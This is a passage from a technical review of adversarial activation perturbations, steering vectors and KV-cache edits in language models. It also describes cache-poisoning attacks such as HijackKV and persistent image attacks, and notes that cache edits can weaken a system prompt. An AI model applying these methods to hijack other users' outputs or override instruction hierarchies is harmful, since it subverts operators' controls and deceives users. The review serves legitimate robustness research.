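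According to the algebra, the effects of adding the same vector at these two places would differ only by the reaction of one MLP. That reaction could explain the difference in their results, but so could the change of direction. As a check on their code, they also steered the stream after layer 15 with a vector of the same length, 200, along the direction that the model's output matrix uses to tell "2" from "3". This moved the margin by +49.81 and −59.19. Changing the direction at one site multiplied the effect by about 40 to 50, whereas changing the site only doubled it. At layer 13, steering the stream along the direction computed there moved the margin the wrong way.

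So the direction computed from averages was weak in this model, not the residual stream itself. PGD at the same length would have found a direction at least as strong as the output-matrix direction. It is still plausible that averages give a better direction at the attention output, which contains only what the layer has just gathered from the prompt, not everything the stream has accumulated. This would help someone building steering vectors, but it is little evidence of which site is more vulnerable to an optimised attack.

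### Editing single heads

An attention block adds up the contributions of its heads, a = Σ Wⱼrⱼ, where rⱼ is the output of head j. In Llama-2-7B, each of the 32 heads outputs 128 numbers and the stream has 4,096, so perturbing one head can move the stream in only 128 independent directions. Perturbing all the heads together can produce any change in the attention output, as long as the output matrix is invertible. But a budget on the heads' outputs allows a larger δ in the directions that the output matrix stretches and a smaller one in those it shrinks.

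An optimised attack on one head can't beat an optimised attack on the whole attention output if both may change the stream by the same length. Steering vectors, however, can work better when they edit a smaller part of the output. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-chat towards correct answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model scored 70.52 per cent without steering. Steering a whole head in layer 27 raised this to 71.56 or 73.70 per cent, depending on the method, but steering just one of the head's 128 numbers raised it to 74.53 per cent. Steering four helpful numbers together raised the score further, while adding two harmful ones to the four lowered it. They found a similar mixture of helpful and harmful numbers in an MLP output.

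Choosing the best of about 32 numbers somewhat overstates how well the chosen one works. More importantly, a steering vector for the whole head includes both helpful and harmful changes, and dropping the harmful ones improves it. PGD over the whole head could do the same by setting those entries of δ to zero. The result therefore points to a problem with how people construct steering vectors, but doesn't show that fewer numbers make a better attack surface.

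Steering individual heads instead of the residual stream also does not necessarily change what a steering vector controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector built from multiple-choice questions pushes the model towards an answer's meaning or its letter. They built vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected" behaviour, and then reassigned the letters. Steering the residual stream in four models favoured the old letter over the old meaning under all five reassignments. They then steered individual heads, chosen by how well a simple classifier could predict the label from each head's output. On average over three models, steering again favoured the old letter under all five reassignments.

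The measured effect on the old letter was larger with heads, at 6.26 to 7.34 against 3.00 to 4.13 for the stream. Gao and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each method, so they don't take this as evidence that heads work better. They also kept only the models in which head steering had worked on validation data. That excluded Llama-3.1-8B, where no tested combination of up to 48 heads and four strengths pushed the model towards the target, although residual steering did work. In that model, the classifier still predicted the label correctly from the best head 78.5 per cent of the time. So a head can contain information about an answer without being a good place to change it, at least with a direction taken from averages.

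### Replacing instead of adding

Many experiments use activation patching, which replaces a signal with its value from another run of the model. The equivalence between sites fails under patching, because replacing the stream at a layer's exit discards everything the model has accumulated at that position, whereas replacing the MLP output discards only that block's contribution. The skip connection still carries h′ forward.

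In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a text instruction. They recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them over its activations during another, to see which task the robot would perform. In most of the models they replaced the full residual stream at a layer's exit, but SmolVLA's code bypasses the usual exit point, so there they replaced the MLP output instead.

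Among time steps with a clear winner, the robot's movements followed the inserted task 99.6 per cent of the time with the model π0.5, but only 52.1 per cent of the time with SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, which interleaves the layers that process images and text with those that generate movement. The gentler intervention could also explain the resistance, since the skip connection preserved part of the original task. However, a third model, GR00T N1.5, followed the inserted task only 57.0 per cent of the time even though they replaced its full stream. Within SmolVLA, the same MLP replacement had far more effect in the movement layers (78.6 per cent) than in the image and text layers (25.6 per cent). Architecture clearly matters, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of the injection site.

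The problem is worse when Grant and colleagues set a signal to zero. Zeroing the full output of any single layer reduced X-VLA's success to zero on every group of tasks. Zeroing one of SmolVLA's MLP outputs lowered its average success from 74.8 to 71.0 per cent on one group and from 41.2 to 19.2 per cent on the hardest. Grant and colleagues warn that the full-layer figures are upper bounds on a layer's importance. Zeroing a layer's full output removes the whole stream, which is much more than one block's contribution.

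*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compares the stream with individual components in one model, using prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a document that the model reads. The experiment swapped activations at the hidden passage between a run in which the passage gave a command and a run in which it only described one. At both of the layers chosen for closer study, replacing the full stream at the layer's entry changed the model's behaviour more than replacing individual components did, even after subtracting the effect of random perturbations of the same size. We would expect this from the algebra, because the stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers, while a component contributes only its own. The result is good evidence that the stream is the better site for transplanting a whole state, but it doesn't show that an added δ of fixed length does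 more damage there.

Replacement can also make a site look unimportant even when adding a vector there has a large effect. Bianco and Shiller's steering had its largest effect at the attention output of layer 14. When they replaced that output with its average on pleasure prompts or on pain prompts, the margins in the two cases differed by only 0.06. The natural difference between the two kinds of prompt at that site was evidently far too small to match the effect of adding a vector of length 200.

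*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* compares additive steering with methods that move an activation part of the way towards a target or rotate it within a plane. It notes that the latter methods have no setting directly comparable to the length of an added vector. To compare them fairly with PGD, a researcher would have to compute the vector each method effectively adds to the stream and match the lengths of those vectors.

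### Output norms and parallel blocks

In models that normalise block outputs, such as Gemma 2, the equivalence holds only if δ is added after the output norm. If δ is added before it, the stream receives Norm(m + δ), whose length is fixed apart from the norm's learned scaling. Suppose the raw output m has length 10. A δ of length 10 at right angles to m turns the block's contribution by 45 degrees, and one of length 1,000 turns it by just over 89. However large ε is, the attacker can at most reverse the contribution. The norm can also amplify a small δ if m is much shorter than its normalised version.

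The two points are easy to confuse in code, because a hook on the attention module usually captures the raw output, before the norm. This affects how to read the pain and pleasure results, which come from Gemma 2. Bianco and Shiller describe their attention site as the output after the heads have been combined, which could be before or after the norm. If they added the vector before the norm, a length of 200 there isn't the same budget as a length of 200 in the residual stream after all.

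Other models, such as GPT-J and Pythia, run the two blocks in parallel:

h″ = h + Attention(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

In a parallel layer, the MLP does not take the attention output as input, so there is no separate injection point between the two blocks. Adding δ to the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream at the layer's exit gives the same result. He et al. write every layer as the old stream plus an attention update plus an MLP update, "for notational simplicity". For Pythia-1.4B, this also describes the order of computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which they also use, the MLP update depends on the attention update, which the formula does not show, so adding δ to one is not equivalent to adding it to the other.

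### The missing PGD comparison

No published study appears to have compared PGD on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream while keeping everything else fixed. Studies of optimised attacks vary the layer and the budget. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* restricted the attacker to one layer at a time while training Qwen3-8B. Attacks on layers 8 to 16 produced the most robust models, and attacks on the embedding or the final layers helped much less. Increasing ε also helped, but raising it beyond 1 added little.

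A sweep like this also provides some evidence about perturbing MLP outputs. Qwen3 has serial blocks and no output norm, so attacking the residual stream at a layer's exit with a fixed ε is the same as attacking that layer's MLP output. If the sweep applied its perturbations at layer exits, the middle layers' MLP outputs were also the most useful ones to train against. The sweep provides no evidence about the points between attention and MLP, and like the other LAT results, it measures the trained model rather than the strength of the attack.

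The missing experiment is the same-layer PGD test suggested earlier for queries, keys and values, run instead at the layer's entry, between its attention and MLP blocks, and at its exit. It would take little compute. All three perturbations should use the same absolute ε because they are all added to the residual stream. A fourth run on the MLP output would check the code, since it should reproduce the result at the exit. In the middle of a deep network, the three points will probably give similar results because only one or two blocks separate them and many more follow. Larger differences are more likely in the last layers, where Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained for the exit couldn't match one trained for the entry.

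## Perturbing cached keys and values

An edit to the KV cache affects only the tokens computed afterwards, and the effect depends on whether it changes a key or a value. Experiments that edit the cache directly mostly use steering vectors, rescaling, noise or blocks copied from another run. The strongest optimised attacks instead alter a text or image input so that the model itself computes the harmful keys and values.

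### What each edit does to one head

For a later token with query q, an attention head's output is r = Σ αⱼvⱼ. The weights αⱼ come from the scores q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key.

The attention weights don't depend on the values, so adding δ to vⱼ moves the output by exactly αⱼδ and leaves the contributions of all other tokens unchanged. For example, a value change of length 10 at a token with weight 0.05 moves the output by 0.5.

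Adding δ to kⱼ raises that token's score by Δ = q·δ/√d. The softmax, which turns scores into weights, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so the new weight is

α′ⱼ = αⱼe^Δ / (1 − αⱼ + αⱼe^Δ)

If the score rises by 2, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.28. The weights must still sum to one, so every other token loses 24 per cent of its weight. Write m for the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by attention. The output then changes by

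r′ − r = (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)(vⱼ − m)

Editing one key can therefore move the output only along the line segment between m and vⱼ, while editing a value can move it in any direction and, without a limit on the perturbation's size, by any distance.

Whether editing a token's key or its value moves the output more depends on how much attention the token already gets. Suppose the token's value vⱼ is 10 away from m, the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Editing the key to raise the score by 2 moves the output by 2.3 if the attention weight starts at 0.05, but by only 0.85 if it starts at 0.9. Changing the value by a vector of length 10 moves the output by 0.5 at a weight of 0.05 and by 9 at a weight of 0.9. So it makes sense to edit the key when the token's attention weight is low and the value when it is high.

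Changing both gives more than the sum of the two effects. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, expand the joint change into three parts:

Σ Δαⱼ vⱼ + Σ αⱼ Δvⱼ + Σ Δαⱼ Δvⱼ

The first part comes from redirected attention and the second from altered content. The third exists only when both attention and content change. In the example, the altered value has weight 0.28 instead of 0.05, so it moves the output by 2.8 instead of 0.5.

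The choice of positions to perturb matters differently for keys and values. Adding the same δ to every value moves the output by δ, as in Sinii and colleagues' experiment. But adding the same δ to every stored key shifts all their scores equally, and the softmax cancels that shift. The only remaining effect is that the edited tokens receive more or less attention relative to newly generated ones, whose keys have not changed.

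The direction of a perturbation δ also matters more for keys than for values. Only the part of δ along the query q changes the attention score. With 128 entries per key, a random δ typically has about one eleventh of its length in that direction, so a δ aligned with q changes the score roughly eleven times as much as noise of the same length. But each new token has a new query, and the same δ may raise the score for one and lower it for the next. Perturbing a value shifts the attention output in the same direction for every query, by an amount that depends on the attention weight.

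### Several heads read the same cached vector

In models with grouped-query attention, perturbing a cached key or value affects several heads at once. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Adding δ to a shared value changes the attention output by Σ αₕWₕδ over the four heads, where αₕ is the weight head h gives that position and Wₕ is its part of the output matrix. Adding δ to a shared key changes each head's score by qₕ·δ/√d, which may be positive in one head and negative in another.

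One edit therefore affects four heads, but the attacker can't control each head's response separately. The same constraint affects people who edit the cache to make a model safer. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for heads that favour a user's instruction over a conflicting system instruction. When they find one, they edit the value it shares with the other heads in its group, even though those heads may have been working properly.

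### Keys depend on their position

Most current models use rotary position encoding, which tells the attention block how far apart two tokens are. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Focusing Condition* (2026) writes the rotation as a factor e^(imθ) for position m, where θ differs between pairs. With R(m) for the whole rotation, the score between a query at position t and a key at position j is

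(R(t)q) · (R(j)k) / √d = q · (R(j − t)k) / √d

so only the distance between them counts. Values have no rotation.

A key edit is hard to move because stored keys are already rotated according to their position. If a researcher computes the difference between two stored keys at position p and adds it to the key at position j, its rotation is wrong by p − j positions. In the standard design, the fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token, so moving the edit by three tokens puts that pair off by 172 degrees, which nearly reverses it. The slowest pairs hardly turn at all, so part of the edit is preserved.

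In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) added differences between cached states to both keys and values. At full strength, only 27 per cent of the outputs were still coherent, which Pustovit attributes to the rotation of keys taken from different positions. That is probably part of the explanation, but a researcher who knows both positions can correct the error by rotating the difference by R(j − p), and Pustovit reports no test of this. Another experiment in the paper suggests that misplaced keys don't always do severe damage. When two independently built caches both started at position zero, accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 84 to 78 per cent. Adding differences to keys has another problem, because the softmax amplifies any error in a score exponentially.

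### Why the timing of the edit matters

Suppose someone changes token 5's cached key and value in layer 10 after prefill. Token 5 has already passed through the whole model, so its residual stream and its keys and values in layers 11 and above don't change. A δ added to token 5's residual stream during prefill would have changed all of these.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the cached keys and values at every layer at once. Edits to a finished cache stay separate, whereas vectors added to the residual stream at every layer each build on the earlier ones. The researchers argue that keeping the edits separate eliminates the amplification that makes ordinary activation steering unstable.

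The argument holds at the edited position but not for the tokens that attend to it. When a newly generated token attends to the edited cache in layer 1, the edit changes its residual stream, so it attends to the edited cache in layer 2 with an altered query. By the last layer, it has absorbed an edit from every layer, and its own keys and values go into the cache for the next token. Cache steering can also be too strong. When Belitsky and colleagues steered a small model towards one style of reasoning without tuning the strength, half of its outputs repeated the opening label in a loop.

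Waiting until after prefill also limits the edit's effect. Later tokens in the prompt have already attended to the original token 5, and their cached vectors still reflect it. The unaltered information can therefore still affect the reply through those vectors.

The delay also causes a problem at the final prompt position. The first token of the reply is chosen from the model's output at that position, so editing the position's cached keys and values afterwards can't change that token. Belitsky and colleagues solve this by appending a neutral "offset token", such as a newline. After the model processes the real final token, they edit its cache entry. The model then processes the offset token using the edited cache and predicts the first token of the reply. Since the offset token can affect the reply by itself, a fair comparison should also include it in the unsteered run.

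Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, move a cache from one model to another without the extra token. They run both models on the last prompt token, taking the keys and values from the first model and the next-word probabilities from the second.

### Cache steering against activation steering

Belitsky and colleagues wanted small models to reason step by step before answering. They prepared pairs of prompts in which one prompt's worked examples included the reasoning and the other's gave only the answers. They averaged the difference in keys and values at the final token and added it once, at the final prompt position, in every layer. They compared this with ordinary activation steering, which added a vector to one middle layer at every new token. The study tested steering vectors and did not search for a worst-case perturbation.

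Cache steering gave higher accuracy in 19 of 24 combinations of model and task. It did worse in five, three of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model and task | No steering | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, GSM8K | 17.44% | 23.81% | 18.04% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.54% | 68.38% | 67.17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 76.34% | 76.50% | 75.81% |
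| Phi-4-mini, PIQA | 78.29% | 80.74% | 79.33% |
| Qwen2-0.5B, ARC-Challenge | 39.51% | 40.69% | 40.36% |

In two of these cases, cache steering was also worse than no steering. When the models sampled tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, cache steering scored slightly lower than no steering on GSM8K for five of the six models. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to show their reasoning on such a well-known test, which would leave little for steering to add.

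Many of cache steering's wins are also small. With Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, a science test, it beat activation steering by 1.2 percentage points, but changing only the number of worked examples used to build its vector shifted cache steering's accuracy by up to 3.4 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the injection site, because cache steering edited all layers at one position while activation steering edited one layer at many positions, and the strengths of the two methods have no common scale.

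Accuracy is a poor measure of how much an edit changes behaviour, and reply length is more informative here. Averaged over the four tasks, cache steering lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's replies from 156 to 297 tokens, while asking the model to think step by step lengthened them only to 175. A single edit at one position can evidently change a whole reply.

The method can change both keys and values, but the search over settings set the key strength to zero in nearly every case, so the results are almost entirely about values. One reason may be that keys are rotated according to position. The prompts that supplied the vectors differed in length from the prompts that received them, and the method as described does not correct for this.

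### Steering with values alone, or with keys alone

Two papers from 2026 deliberately leave the keys unchanged. After the failure with keys, Pustovit steered only the cached values, using the difference between caches built from careful and careless code. The test counted signs of defensive programming, such as error handling, in 15 coding tasks. The score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 in Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 in Llama-3.1-8B, and all outputs remained valid code. Putting the examples in the prompt as text raised the scores about twice as much, to 3.67 and 3.80.

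Both models' outputs broke down when the perturbation was too strong. Qwen reached this limit early, with only 20 per cent of its outputs valid at one and a half times the best strength. Editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect in Qwen and most of it in Llama, while editing the last third did almost nothing. The sample was only fifteen tasks, but the layer results were similar in both models.

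Strong value steering also damaged unrelated abilities. Pustovit used the cache to supply facts while steering towards a formal style. The steering strength that had worked best for code cut accuracy from 72.5 to 40.5 per cent. A third of that strength left accuracy intact but had less effect on style.

Zeng and colleagues rescale values instead of adding a vector. In the heads that favour the user instruction, they multiply the cached values of a conflicting system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25. This has the same effect on a head's output as multiplying the two attention weights by those factors without renormalising the rest. The edit raised the share of simple conflicts in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent. Scaling the attention weights themselves worked less well in every setting they tried. This may be partly because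 the softmax takes any weight added to one token from all the others.

The choice of heads mattered a great deal. Editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6 per cent, and editing only those the method had rejected gave 5.4 per cent. Editing every head gave 83.9 per cent, slightly better than editing only the selected ones. However, it made the output collapse into repetition 14 times as often, though still in only 0.29 per cent of cases.

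This work aims to protect system instructions, but the operation also works in reverse. In another test, both instructions came from the user, and one was attributed to a person of higher rank. When Zeng and colleagues suppressed that instruction and boosted the other, Llama's compliance with the senior person fell from 42.1 to 14.9 per cent. Someone able to edit a cache could presumably weaken a system prompt in the same way. Zeng and colleagues also found that safety scores can rise when the edit is extremely strong because the model no longer writes coherent text, so it is worth checking coherence whenever an edit seems to change a model's safety.

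Editing keys can nevertheless be a good way to steer a model. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys of a marked passage before the attention block uses them, so that the model attends more to that passage. Ge and colleagues developed the approach further and compared key edits with joint edits of keys and values. One of their tests measured how often a model answers in line with a statement in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. Qwen3-4B did so 45 per cent of the time without steering and 99 per cent of the time with edited keys.

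Adding value edits improved the main measure in only two of 15 combinations of model and task, tied in one, and lowered it in the other 12. The largest drop was for Gemma3-12B, from 98.9 to 93.4 per cent on the test with contradictory statements. So value edits are not better in general. These key edits rescale part of each token's existing key, and the passage they highlight already contains the right answer, so redirecting attention is enough. Pustovit and Belitsky and colleagues were trying to add something that the prompt did not contain, which changing keys alone can't do.

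### Corrupted keys

*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) is the adversarial study that works most directly on keys, but it is weaker than its headline figures suggest. Its method, Malicious Token Injection, adds random noise to cached keys, sets them to zero or rotates them. On SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question within a passage, noise reduced the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 77.4 to 7.2. On a sentiment test, it reduced accuracy from 91.0 to 69.5 per cent.

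Both results come from noise with a standard deviation of 5.0, although the described experiments use 0.01 to 0.2. If the entries of a query are about 1 in size, noise of 5.0 randomly shifts each score by around 5, which multiplies or divides the token's share of attention by about 150. The head then attends almost at random. Noise of 0.2 changes the shares by a factor of only about 1.2. A model with random attention will unsurprisingly fail to locate an answer, so we can learn little about small perturbations from that result.

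Other parts of the study have more serious problems:

- Gemma-7B scored zero on the defence test before any attack, which Hossain and colleagues put down to mismatched labels.
- An agent in the style of AutoGPT also succeeded zero per cent of the time before the attack, so its "unchanged" success rate carries no information.
- GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B both scored exactly 60 per cent under attack, with every defence and with none. The attack had done no damage that a defence could repair.
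- Most of the tests that vary the layer and the strength use DistilBERT, which reads a whole text at once and has no generation cache. The two headline results may come from it too, since they altered layer 3, the middle of DistilBERT's six layers, and the paper doesn't name the model.

Zeroing a key does not erase the token, although the study describes it that way. A zero key gives an attention score of zero, so the token may receive more attention than before if its score had been negative. Erasing the token requires masking it.

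Hossain and colleagues also derive from the formula above that if δ has length at most ε, the score changes by at most ‖q‖ε/√d. They extend this limit to the model's next-word scores, but their derivation leaves out the values and all the later layers, which also affect those scores. The study describes an optimised attack that uses gradient steps to choose the key change, but its results tables list only the three fixed kinds of damage, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable keys are to PGD.

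### Caches copied from another run

An attacker can overwrite part of the cache with keys and values from another run instead of adding a vector. In the History Swapping experiments, Ganesh and colleagues had four Qwen3 models explain how to make espresso. Partway through each reply, they replaced the most recent 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the cache with a block from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

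The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, all of which overwrote every layer. Replacing only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed it. If a third of the runs overwrote every layer, which is consistent with the counts, about 59 per cent of those runs succeeded. Partial swaps probably failed because an edit to a finished cache doesn't spread to other layers at the same position, so three quarters of the layers still held the history of the espresso answer. No run replaced more than a quarter of the layers but fewer than all of them.

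Larger swaps didn't always have a larger effect. In one series with Qwen3-8B, replacing 25 per cent of the cache changed the topic about 800 tokens later, replacing 50 per cent made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space, and replacing 75 per cent changed the topic immediately. That last reply still ended with a table about coffee. Ganesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had planned the table early and that the plan survived in the part of the cache they hadn't replaced.

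Rotary encoding may account for some of this irregularity. The published algorithm copies the start of the star cache into a later stretch of the espresso cache, with no stated correction to the keys. If the software stores keys after rotation, as is usual, the copied tokens appear to be hundreds of positions further away than they are. The experiment used only one pair of topics, so it can't separate this effect from that of the new content.

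Loos and Eberle's swaps avoid both mismatches because the two caches hold the same text at the same positions. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had the original model generate its reply from the fine-tuned model's cache. Habits such as answering in German mostly carried over, as did part of a harmful tendency. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 7.2 per cent of test prompts. The original model's rate rose from 0 to 4.8 per cent when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for both the prompt and the reply. Skills such as extracting structured records generally did not carry over. Keys and values alone can therefore trigger behaviour a model can already produce, but they rarely supply an ability its weights lack.

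An attacker can also add entries instead of replacing them. *Memory Inception* (2026) steers models by inserting extra keys and values computed from text. A new entry with weight α multiplies every existing token's weight by 1 − α, by the same algebra as before.

### Harmful cache states made by text

All the edits so far require access to the cache. The *HijackKV* attack requires only the ability to send text to a service that stores a passage's keys and values and reuses them whenever the passage appears, whatever comes before it. Those keys and values depend on the text that came before the passage when they were computed. If an attacker places optimised text before a common, harmless passage, such as a company's list of frequent questions, that text can influence the stored vectors. Another user who submits the same passage then gets an altered answer, even though their prompt contains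 no adversarial text.

The experiments used questions with a known answer and tried to make the model give a specific wrong one. The paper reports an average success rate of 94 per cent. This matches the mean rate of changing the answer in any way, across all the models, datasets and reuse methods in its main results. The mean rate of producing the attacker's chosen answer is about 90 per cent.

These systems commonly recompute some of the reused vectors to preserve quality. On one dataset, recomputing a tenth of them lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave the chosen answer from 100 per cent to between 85 and 94 per cent, depending on how the system picked which tokens to recompute. Without an attack, the unmodified reuse method reduced accuracy on that dataset from 73 to 58 per cent.

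Ordinary cache reuse, which requires all the preceding text to match, is immune to this attack because the stored keys and values are the ones the model would have computed anyway. Pustovit's experiments support this. Across 700 questions, supplying facts as a cache instead of as the same text in the prompt never changed whether the answer was right.

This guarantee fails if a system drops text but keeps vectors computed while the text was present. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack on a service that discards the model's intermediate reasoning but keeps the cache of the response that followed. Poisoned reasoning still influenced later answers, with success rates of up to 79 per cent when the same query was repeated and 16 to 46 per cent for other queries.

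### Images that persist after removal

Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, measured how long such an influence can last. They changed each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, so that a model would chat normally until the user asked a certain question and then give an answer the attacker had chosen, such as recommending a particular share. Before that question came, they masked the image so that no later token could attend to it.

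An image optimised in the usual way, while visible throughout, never succeeded after masking. Dobre and colleagues then optimised new images with the mask in place. The gradient could reach the image only through the keys and values computed for the intervening tokens while they could still attend to it, so the attack had to work through the cache. On Qwen3-VL-8B, these images succeeded about 80 to 90 per cent of the time for two of the chosen answers and 40 to 60 per cent for the other two. Some remained effective when the model could attend to the image only during the first exchange.

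To confirm that the attack acted through the cache, Dobre and colleagues kept the text of the conversation fixed and swapped the cache. The attack worked only with a cache computed while the altered image was present. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text should therefore remove the attack, but systems that handle long conversations often avoid rebuilding because it takes time and can lower accuracy. The researchers also trained attacks to survive when a system replaces the conversation with a summary but keeps the summary's original keys and values.

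Someone who tested a model's cache only with an image optimised without the mask could wrongly conclude that removing the image makes the model safe. Published tests of direct edits to keys and values may also understate the risk, because most of them used noise, copied blocks or averaged steering vectors rather than searching for the worst case.

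## Every prompt position or only the last

A perturbation at the final prompt position can change the model's next token directly, while one at an earlier position can affect it only through attention. Perturbing every prompt position is at least as strong at a given per-position ε, because the attacker could leave the other positions alone, but much of the advantage may come from the larger total budget. Fort's experiments use optimised attacks, but most of the other evidence comes from steering vectors. No published study appears to have run PGD on every position and on only the last with matched budgets.

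### Two routes to the output

Suppose a researcher adds δ to the residual stream after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, at the last token of a 64-token prompt. The model predicts the first token of the reply from the stream at that position after layer 32. The skip connections give δ a direct route there, so δ can change the prediction even if no attention head responds to it.

If the researcher adds δ at token 40 instead, it can affect the reply only if later positions attend to token 40 in layer 11 or above. To change the first reply token, the effect has to reach position 64, either directly or through the tokens in between. Attention usually shrinks the effect on the way, because each head scales a change in token 40's value by the weight it gives that token. Many heads in many layers can add to the effect, and so can perturbations at the other 62 earlier positions.

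A perturbation at the final prompt position directly affects only the first reply token. It affects later tokens through attention, like any other prompt position. But the first reply token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so changing it can alter the rest of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few reply tokens. Where that is true, attacking the final position alone can be very effective, because it can replace the opening of a refusal.

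The choice of layer affects the two routes differently. After the last layer, only the direct route is left, and *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) notes that steering there easily causes repetition. One layer earlier, a δ at token 40 can reach position 64 through only one attention block. Near the end of the network, attacking all prompt positions therefore has little more effect on the first reply token than attacking only the final position. The difference between the two position sets should be easier to see in early and middle layers.

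### Counting ε across positions

Let δᵢ be the vector added at position i. A per-position budget requires ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i, while a joint budget requires √(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) ≤ ε. If the vectors at 64 positions each have length 1, their joint norm is √64 = 8. A joint budget of 1 spread evenly over 64 positions limits each vector to length 1/8.

With a per-position budget, PGD shrinks only the vectors that have become too long. With a joint budget, it shrinks all the vectors by the same factor, so the search can use nearly the whole budget on the few positions that matter most.

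Under either rule, a perfect search over all positions can't do worse than one over the final position alone, so the useful question is how much better it does. For small perturbations, the gradient gives an estimate. If gᵢ is the gradient of the attacker's loss at position i, the best attack changes the loss by about:

- ε‖g₆₄‖ when it perturbs only the final position
- ε√(Σ‖gᵢ‖²) when it perturbs all positions under a joint budget
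- εΣ‖gᵢ‖ when it perturbs all positions under a per-position budget

The table shows this calculation for ε = 1 in two hypothetical cases. In the first, all 64 gradients have length 1. In the second, the final position's gradient has length 10 and the rest have length 1.

| Attack | Equal gradients | Final position dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Final position only | 1 | 10 |
| All positions, joint budget | 8 | 12.8 |
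| All positions, per-position budget | 64 | 73 |

When the final position dominates, these estimates make perturbing every position 7.3 times as effective as perturbing only the last if each position has its own budget, but only 28 per cent more effective if all positions share one. A paper that reports "ε = 1" without specifying the type of budget could be using either. The estimates don't replace running the attack, because the effects of larger perturbations interact and saturate, but a single backward pass gives the gradients they need at all 64 positions of a real prompt.

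Prompt length also complicates the comparison. Under a per-position budget, longer test prompts may look more vulnerable just because the attacker can perturb more positions. A joint budget fixes the total but leaves less for each token of a long prompt. Reporting the number of perturbed positions, the largest norm at any one position and the joint norm would let readers compare results under either budget.

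### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how an attacker's control grows with the number of perturbed positions. The attack adds a separate vector to each of the first a tokens, directly after the embedding layer and before any transformer layer. Fort chose random tokens for both the prompt and the target reply, then optimised the vectors for 300 steps to make the model produce the target. The measure t_max is the target length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of positions:

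t_max = κa

In Pythia-1.4B, perturbing one position gave a t_max of 124 tokens, two gave 262, four gave 511 and eight gave 910. The constant κ, the number of output tokens per perturbed position, was about 128 for this model and 24 for the much smaller Pythia-70M.

Fort's explanation is that the attacker needs enough input bits to determine the output bits. A position with d entries of p bits each gives the attacker dp bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits. The number of input bits needed per output bit is therefore

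χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

Pythia-70M has 512 entries per position at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. These control 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so χ is about 21.7. Fort summarises the results as a stable 16 to 25 input bits per output bit across model families. That range fits the five Pythia models well, at 15.0 to 25.0, but the other three are higher, at 26.8 for Phi-1.5, 28.9 for TinyStories-33M and 49.0 for Phi-1. Phi-1 has the same width as Pythia-1.4B, but one perturbed position in Phi-1 controls only a third as many tokens.

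Fort also tried perturbing only a random fraction f of each vector's entries, and requiring one perturbation to work on n prompts at once, each with its own target. The results fitted t_max = κfa/n. Perturbing half the entries at eight positions should therefore give about as much control as perturbing all the entries at four. Under this law, adding positions helps only because it gives the attacker more numbers to control.

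The law doesn't measure how much stronger an attack on every position is than an attack on the last, because it describes what an attacker can dictate with free choice of the vectors, not how the damage grows under a fixed ε. Fort describes no limit on the size of the vectors. The optimiser, Adam, typically moves each entry by up to about its learning rate per step. That rate was 0.1, so 300 steps could move an entry by up to about 30. One published example changes an entry by more than 8.

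In the standard runs, the attacker controlled the entire prompt, so increasing a made both the prompt longer and the attack larger. When a was 1, the only perturbed position was both the first and the last in the prompt. It is a little strong to say that the attacker "dictated" t_max tokens, because Fort scores each run by the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly, and at t_max only about half are right on average.

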